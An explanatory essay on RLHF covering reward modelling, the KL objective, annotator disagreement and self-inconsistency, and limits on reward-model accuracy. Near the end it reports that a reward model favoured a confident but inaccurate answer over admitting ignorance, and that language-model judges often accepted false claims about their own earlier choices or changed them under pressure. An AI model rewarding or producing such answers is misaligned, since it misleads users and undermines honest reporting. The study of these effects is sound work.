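# What RLHF is meant to achieve when human preferences are inconsistent and reward models only partly agree with them

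## How RLHF works and where its purpose becomes unclear

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's choices. To train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, developers have people read two replies to the same request and pick one. They collect many thousands of these picks, build a second model that predicts them, and train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022, and it has been a standard part of building chatbots since.

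Many requests to a chatbot have no right answer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints the replies Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT gave in February 2025 to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in rhyming couplets and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes more loosely and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory, which makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Some readers may prefer the first for its metre, while others may prefer the second for its memory joke. Lambert contrasts this request with asking who the president of the United States is, which has one right answer. No fact settles which poem is better, but training needs a label, so somebody picks one, and that choice enters the data in the same form as a choice between a true answer and a false one.

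### The three steps

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that most later work follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet. Models at that stage make poor assistants. When Lambert gave a much later model of this kind the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then rambled on to the rights of plant breeders. To teach GPT-3 the form of an answer, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is what the user types in). They then fine-tuned the model on these replies, continuing its training on this smaller set.

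Next, people called annotators judged the answers. One annotator's choice between two answers to the same prompt is called a comparison. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saves labour because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a comparison need not be correct, or even good, because the label records only that it looked better than the other answer.

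In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No human judged the answers at this stage. The model being trained is usually called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

### What the score measures

To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs some rule that connects the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

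P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the annotator has a 50 percent chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73 percent if A leads by one point, 88 percent if it leads by two and 95 percent if it leads by three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often one will beat the other.

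Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison carries a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.1 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90 percent chance and 2.3 if it gave it 10 percent. The standard check afterwards is reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (those not used in fitting) in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. For InstructGPT it was around 70 percent. In the course slides *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a model that predicts choices better does not necessarily train a better chatbot.

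The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets zero at the average score of the human-written summaries in its dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that even adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. So if a poem about a goldfish scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, that does not show that the poem is better.

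The gap between two answers' reward scores measures how reliably people pick one over the other, not how much better it is. If two answers differ by one spelling mistake, nearly everyone picks the one without it, and the gap is wide. Annotators might split evenly between two answers to a medical question, giving them equal scores even though one would badly hurt a patient.

### Training against the score

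The policy's training looks for the largest value of this expression:

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. The policy is π, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before RLHF. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely have given. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

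Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores become unreliable on text that is very different, and optimizing for higher scores there can make the answers worse.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

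π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be divided by their total over all possible answers to give probabilities. An answer that the reference policy would never give stays at zero, however high its score. This fits a remark in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The process used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3.

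The goldfish poems show what β does. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of them, and 70 annotators out of 100 prefer the couplets. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the couplets a lead of ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The formula turns that lead into these probabilities:

| β | Couplets | Memory joke |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
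| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At β = 1 the policy happens to reproduce the annotators' split, but at β = 0.1 the thirty people who liked the memory joke have almost no influence on what users will read. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes the limiting case, in which there is no penalty and the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. Real training only approximates these ideal policies, but lowering β still shifts it toward higher-scoring answers. Developers think of β mostly as protection against a faulty reward model, but it also determines how much of a minority's taste survives, and the comparisons contain no information about where to set it.

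Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which drops the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but keeps the same objective and assumptions about preferences.

### When one number can stand for a preference

RLHF assumes that numbers can represent a person's preferences. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is possible when the preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as getting B for certain. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A among its prizes to the same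 gamble with B in A's place. If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, each option can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest average number.

A policy is a gamble because it can write a different poem each time it gets the same prompt. The E in the objective averages scores over the possible answers, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the usual justification for treating such an average as something a person wants more of. But annotators compare finished answers, never gambles. The spacing between the scores comes from how often people choose each answer, which is different from how they would choose between gambles.

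Lambert says in the lecture that "essentially none" of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can become intransitive when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. A cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, violates transitivity. Having many dimensions can violate completeness, since a person may have no view on whether a kinder answer is better than a cleverer one. Drift and framing are compatible with all four conditions at any given moment, but the preference may have changed by the time anyone uses the score.

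The way teams collect data can also make annotators' preferences look complete when they are not. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two short video clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the dataset. Some early work on language models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces annotators to lean one way.

The theorem is about one person, but a reward model learns from dozens of people and fits a single scoring function to all their choices. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that one hidden reward function generates everyone's choices. On that assumption, annotators share one ranking of the answers, and when two of them disagree, one has picked the lower-scoring answer by chance, much as a stronger chess player sometimes loses. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that the person responds at random.

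That is a reasonable way to treat slips of attention, but a strange way to treat the goldfish example, where the thirty people who preferred the memory joke made no mistake. The fitted score can't distinguish firm disagreement from indecision. The couplets lead by 0.85 if 70 people firmly prefer them and 30 firmly prefer the joke, and also if every person wavers and picks the couplets seven times out of ten. The difference matters to someone deciding what a chatbot should write, because people who waver would be content with either poem, while thirty people in the divided crowd want something else. For cost reasons, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so much of the disagreement never got into the data. They concede that where annotators disagree, a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

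### What the developers wanted from it

The early purpose of RLHF was fairly clear. Christiano and colleagues, working with Atari games and simulated robots, wanted to train agents for tasks where nobody could write down the reward. Their example is a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows what formula over its sensor readings it should maximise, but people can recognise a good attempt, even if they perhaps cannot demonstrate the movement. So the team used people's comparisons between attempts instead of a formula. In many of the tests a true reward did exist, and the researchers hid it from the learner so they could check afterwards how much of it the learner had earned. The backflip had no such formula, so after about an hour of human feedback they could only look at the result. They note that the method is of practical use in cases like this, where no reward formula is available.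 These cases also offer nothing independent to check the result against, though people do mostly agree on what a backflip is.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They wanted summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", meaning the researchers' own. They hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They trained the annotators to agree with them and kept checking that they did, so an annotator who disagreed counted as wrong. Taste still influenced the results. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a companion article to the paper, the annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after correcting for length. Whether the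 extra length was an improvement depends on what a reader wants from a summary. According to the article, the procedure can optimise for a behaviour that someone has already defined, but it is "not a method for determining" what that behaviour should be.

With InstructGPT, the aim widened to following the user's intention, including unstated wishes such as not being lied to. The annotators were not the users, so they had to infer from the prompt alone what the user had meant. Their instructions for handling conflicts between goals also changed between stages. During training they were told to put helpfulness first, but in the final evaluation they were to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used to evaluate the finished policy.

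The training made the models' answers more appealing to annotators, who preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Annotators who had supplied no training data liked the InstructGPT models about as much as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the models that matching the average annotator's preferences may not be desirable in many cases. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, OpenAI thinks that group's preferences should count for more.

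RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers also train models on whether their answers pass the check. Lambert thinks the most compelling account of RLHF's effect is about style. On this account, earlier fine-tuning gets a model to answer questions reliably, and RLHF makes the answers warm and engaging. This describes what the training changes but doesn't explain what a high score is supposed to show. In the edition of 29 November 2026, Lambert still calls what RLHF training offers models the biggest question about it, and says it remains hard to answer.

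## How far people agree with themselves and each other, and reward models with people

A high reward score is a prediction that annotators would pick that answer over others. The prediction is more useful the more often a second annotator would make the same choice and the first would repeat it. Both happen less often than one might guess from a dataset with one winner per comparison.

### Agreement between annotators

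To measure agreement, researchers usually give two people the same pairs of answers and count how often they pick the same one. Random choices would match half the time. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who supplied none of it agreed 77.3 percent. In the earlier summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators agreed with the project's researchers in 77 percent of comparisons, while the researchers, whose judgment defined a good summary, agreed with each other in only 73 percent.

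Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers labelled some of the pairs that crowdworkers had judged, and agreed with them about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The crowdworkers had used their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic chose which of them to keep mainly by the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking whether the workers' choices matched anyone else's. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people recruited online judged pairs from the same dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1 percent of the time, not far above chance.

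Instructions probably explain part of the gap. InstructGPT's annotators had detailed written guidance and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat. (A screening test seems to have mattered less, since the group that reached 77.3 percent had not taken it.) So a high agreement rate can mean that the question has a clear answer, or that the annotators have learned to answer as the researchers would.

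Agreement is not consistently higher in newer datasets. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, had human annotators judge 300 pairs, and they agreed on nearly 80 percent. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had a small group of PhD students judge pairs using explicit written criteria for each one. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Omni-Reward* also removed 15 percent of the samples because the annotators could not agree on a preferred answer, so models trained on the remaining data get no examples of those cases.

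For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, with two students judging each pair. They deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students agreed on 59 percent of the pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 73 percent, because the students could also answer that neither reply was better, and with three options chance agreement falls to about 36 percent. The two students preferred opposite replies on 19 percent of the pairs.

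Large groups are much more consistent than individuals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about where to place advertisements in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences separately in each. The two sets of estimates nearly matched, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Groups can match this closely even when individuals often disagree. If 60 people in 100 prefer one placement, two people chosen at random agree only 52 percent of the time, yet two groups of 500 will almost certainly have the same majority. Bai and colleagues hoped for this "wisdom of the crowd". Pooling judgments makes the majority's choice easy to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who disagree with that choice.

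### Why annotators disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats a dissenting choice as a chance event. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on two datasets with several labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Even without counting pairs on which no one had more than a weak preference, annotators preferred different answers in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

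The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. A pair can have more than one.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
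| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements look reasonable. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself in prose, while the other displayed a command prompt and a question about what came next. Someone who wanted a chat and someone who wanted a simulation would reasonably choose differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75 percent of the disagreements reflect differences like these.

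But the researchers inferred why annotators disagreed from how the two answers differed, rather than asking the annotators. A pair with one long and one short answer will look like a disagreement about length even if the annotators disagreed only because one was tired. Sorting the examples into categories also took some judgment. When three of the researchers labelled new examples independently, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa (another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of just under 0.6.

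Even if disagreements about harm come from lasting differences between people, they are hard to predict from people's demographic and psychological traits. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2.3 percent, or about 7 percent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but these tendencies are of little use for predicting any one person's ratings.

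Dsouza and Kovatchev suspected that the way the question was asked contributed to disagreement. Their students judged the same material once by comparing two answers and once by rating each answer alone from 1 to 5. The sets of badly contested pairs overlapped by only about 25 percent, although pairs that were simply hard should have divided the students both times. Part of this mismatch must be chance, because only two students judged each pair, and two students will often agree even on a pair that splits the population evenly. Agreement was about the same in both formats, which undercuts the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

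Conflicting labels can also teach a reward model to rely on surface cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led early versions to rely on cues such as text format. Wu swapped half the labels in a training set at random, which left the labels with no information about which answer people preferred. The resulting reward model still ranked answers, partly by length.

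### The same annotator asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, tested whether people repeat their own preferences. Participants judged replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they did not have to guess what a stranger had meant. After three days, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They repeated their choice in 74 percent of cases where they had first called an answer much better, but in only 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, with a margin of error of at least ten points, and someone who moved to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Even so, people agreed with their own earlier choices about as often as InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other.

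Dsouza and Kovatchev's students provide a second estimate, because each of them gave both ratings and direct choices. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which two students agreed. One student's choices and ratings pointed in opposite directions for 12 percent of pairs, while two students preferred opposite responses for 19 percent. A good part of the apparent disagreement between people therefore also appears when one person answers a differently worded question.

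People may not notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu's participants picked the better of two answers and then explained the choice on a new page. For 200 of these choices, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and in 91 percent of cases they did not object. One participant had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

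The experiment mainly shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. The 91 percent is not an error rate for RLHF data, because ordinary data collection does not swap answers. The result is also less damning than it looks, because participants had no side-by-side view to check against, and some of their explanations fit the answer they had really chosen, as if they half remembered it.

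Researchers had documented inconsistent answers long before chatbots. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers were so weakly related over time that many people seemed to be replying at random. Researchers call a reply a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but answers because someone asked.

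Other experiments also found that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet, then put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it resembles what happened when Dsouza and Kovatchev's students switched from comparing to rating. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one they already have.

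In 1969, Amos Tversky found that some students' preferences between gambles formed a cycle. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and some students chose the bigger prize each time. The difference in odds was obvious when they compared the first gamble with the last, and the same students then chose the better odds. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first. Tversky had selected his eight students because they showed this tendency in a trial session, so the result shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

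RLHF data would rarely reveal a cycle, in which an annotator prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Detecting one requires the same annotator to compare three answers in all three pairings, and most datasets don't include such comparisons. InstructGPT's data could not reveal a cycle either, because its annotators ranked the answers and a ranking cannot contain one.

### Whether the responses are preferences at all

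Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this psychology to RLHF. They argue that researchers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences before working out how to combine them. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar prompts rated by the same person in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and scored the replies. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

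Some individual annotators were very inconsistent. One gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers to help. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power using its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

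The percentages are weaker evidence than the cases. Of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and giving different scores to different answers is not inconsistent. The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues think that in four of those pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. Annotators rated the second 23 points higher on average, which seems sensible but often breaks the 15-point rule. On the three pairs that ask for the same thing, 29 percent of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent by more than 30.

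For a closer look, the team took the 44 cases in PRISM where one person had scored exactly the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by hand into four categories:

- **Non-attitudes** (25 cases) are ratings with no preference behind them. The greeting is the clearest example, since it is hard to say what view would lead anyone to score it 10 and then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such ratings from training or give them less weight.
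- **Constructed preferences** (14 cases) depend on which consideration came to mind. An annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Here the remedy is to ask a better question.
- **Measurement artifacts** (4 cases) come from a failure in the task. One model merely repeated the user's words, and an annotator gave this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably after not reading it properly the first time. The designers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
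- **Genuine preferences** can be used for training even if they are not yet settled. The single case was a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which one annotator scored 63 and 85.

The distinction between the first two categories is useful. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a person who picks A in three contexts out of four, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. But if the person has no view, or is responding to the wording, the same frequencies don't show a weak preference for A.

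It is harder to say how common each category is, because the 44 cases were all selected for being inconsistent and so give no rate for annotators in general. The researchers' sorting also depended on whether they could imagine a preference about the material. They could not imagine one for greetings, so it is unsurprising that they classed every greeting as a non-attitude. Both datasets also use numerical ratings, and a person who has no idea what score out of 100 a greeting deserves might still reliably choose a polite greeting over a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task and that many such judgments are probably stable.

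In their most quoted result, they report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. They simulated panels of five and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The reported figure is probably the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changes only about 11 percent of verdicts.

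The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so inconsistency does not simply average out. To measure consistency, the team grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme with how widely they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. PluriHarms deliberately includes both milder and more serious prompts, so someone who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will count as consistent, while someone who separates questions about prevention from requests for methods may not. Some of the annotators who counted as inconsistent may therefore have been making finer distinctions. Most annotators' ratings did vary less within a theme than within random groups, which suggests that they followed some pattern.

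Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so the effect of filtering on a chatbot is unknown. They also point out that repetition tests cannot detect when annotators interpret a question differently from its designers. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each can answer with perfect consistency.

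### How accurate a reward model can be

All this limits how well a reward model can do on the standard accuracy test, which usually compares its prediction with one person's label. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers one of two answers. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other:

P(two annotators agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

A perfect predictor of the majority always picks the more popular of two answers, so it matches a single annotator's label with probability max(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who prefer one of the answers. If 70 readers in 100 prefer the goldfish couplets, two readers agree 58 percent of the time, while the predictor matches a reader's choice 70 percent of the time. No predictor can do better without knowing who is judging.

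A model can easily match people more often than they match each other. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, on a sample of about 320 pairs. In *TaP*, language models matched human annotators up to 90 percent of the time, while the annotators matched each other just under 80 percent. A model could get results like these by siding with the majority, without superhuman insight into taste.

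An average agreement of 73 percent does not fix the ceiling on accuracy, because very different crowds produce it:

| How annotators split | Two annotators agree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 46% of pairs unanimous, the rest split evenly | 73% | 73% |
| Half the pairs split 96 to 4, half 64 to 36 | 73% | 80% |
| Every pair split 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% |

If annotators' average agreement is A, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6 percent. The models may have been almost as accurate as possible, or they may have fallen more than ten points short of the ceiling. Collecting several labels for each pair would narrow the range by showing which pairs people disagree on. MultiPref and HelpSteer2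 contain both near-unanimous and divided pairs, so the ceiling is probably somewhere between the two bounds.

The calculation assumes that both annotators come from the same population. Anthropic's 63 percent is the rate of agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so it doesn't limit how well a model can predict crowdworkers. The crowdworkers could all agree with each other and still disagree with the researchers.

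The ceiling also rises if the test uses a majority vote. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, the best predictor matches a single label 84 percent of the time but the majority of three labels 93 percent of the time. Removing contested pairs raises the ceiling too, so accuracy figures from different test sets are hard to compare. A model can exceed the ceiling if it is given the judge's identity. It could learn that one reader likes couplets and another likes jokes, and its accuracy would then be limited only by how often each reader repeats a choice.

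### What the accuracy figures show

Early reward models agreed with people on 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. In Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63 percent of pairs overall. It agreed on 81 percent of the pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55 percent of those where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. The participants who repeated their judgments after three days were also most consistent when they had felt strongly.

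Accuracy can still be low on new kinds of question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied whether people prefer chatbot replies that draws on what the chatbot remembers about them. The replies came from recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, and the test used only the 291 pairs where participants had a clear preference. Ready-made reward models picked the preferred reply 58.8 percent of the time on average, and a language model acting as a judge did so 59.6 percent of the time. Both chose the personalised reply much more often than users did. A reward model trained for this task reached 72.8 percent on people whose choices it had not seen. That may be close to the limit, because people repeated their choices on such pairs only about 74 percent of the time, though that rate comes from just 46 repeated judgments. The trained model's advantage over the ready-made ones came from better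 training data.

A reward model can also score well and still make serious mistakes. Anthropic's got 86 percent on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. People averaged 75 percent on the same test in another group's study. The model's three most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a polished but inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections to one that admitted not knowing. This counts as only one error in an accuracy score, even though training with the model would reward giving inaccurate answers instead of admitting ignorance.

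Reward models can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely their predicted probabilities match annotators' choices. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80 percent chance of winning, annotators choose them about 80 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

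A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about particular pairs. If it predicts 80 percent for a mix of unanimous and evenly split pairs, the overall frequency can still come out right. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models do blur this difference. When annotators agreed on a winner, one model scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on HelpSteer2's 5-point scale. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. Training a Bradley–Terry model on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, did not solve the problem. Training on such scores pushes a policy almost as hard toward one side of a dispute as toward an answer that everyone likes.

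A modest share of wrong training labels also has little effect on a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of it. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Random errors mostly shrink the preferred answer's lead in reward without changing which answer is ahead. If 80 annotators in 100 prefer A and a random 30 percent of the labels flip, 62 labels in 100 still favour A. The reward model should still rank A first, but A's lead falls from 1.39 to 0.49. In Wu's experiments, a small model's average lead halved once about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33 percent.

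Unlike an annotator, a reward model normally gives the same text the same score, and its scores cannot form a cycle. Retraining is therefore a more revealing test of its stability. Retraining Wu's smaller model with 10 percent of the labels swapped reversed its choice on 11 percent of pairs but hardly changed its accuracy. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores reversed 40 percent of its choices, compared with 23 percent for the 30 percent with the widest gaps. People are also least likely to repeat their choices on close pairs, so ordinary human inconsistency may do more damage than the same number of random errors.

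Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, partly because the models agree with one another so often. In *TaP*, they agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev, who tested small models, warn that such agreement may reflect a lack of diversity. Models that agree with one another also may not stand by their choices. Wu asked 15 models from 2024 and 2025 to pick the better of two answers, then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 percent when it had given its choice without reasons. When Wu reported the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, the typical model did so 91 percent of the time.

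## Philosophical arguments about what annotators' judgments are for

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. If a developer hires annotators to apply its own rules, it would want more agreement than that, but it has no reason to want more if they are meant to be a sample of the public. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say which job annotators have, and describes three possibilities: extension, evidence and authority.

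### Three jobs for an annotator

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge tens of thousands of pairs and so hire people to judge as they would. A designer who dislikes a label can change it, because the label was only a guess at the designer's opinion. If two annotators disagree, one of them has guessed wrong or the designers have not made up their minds. The designers should recruit people who think as they do, test them on pairs the designers have already labelled, and drop those who diverge too much. A majority vote is usually good enough for combining labels, since the minority's votes count as noise. An accurate reward model would then predict what the designers would say about answers they have never read. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and used 75 percent agreement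 with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when hiring.

If annotators' judgments are treated as evidence, the assumption is that annotators know something the designers don't, and a designer who overrules them needs a reason to think they are mistaken. When the question is factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the designers should recruit people with the relevant knowledge. If those people disagree, somebody is wrong, and a majority vote is a sensible way to find out who. When the question is what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a word offensive, the designers need a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. They should also keep the percentage of annotators who gave each answer, because the disagreement is part of what they are measuring.

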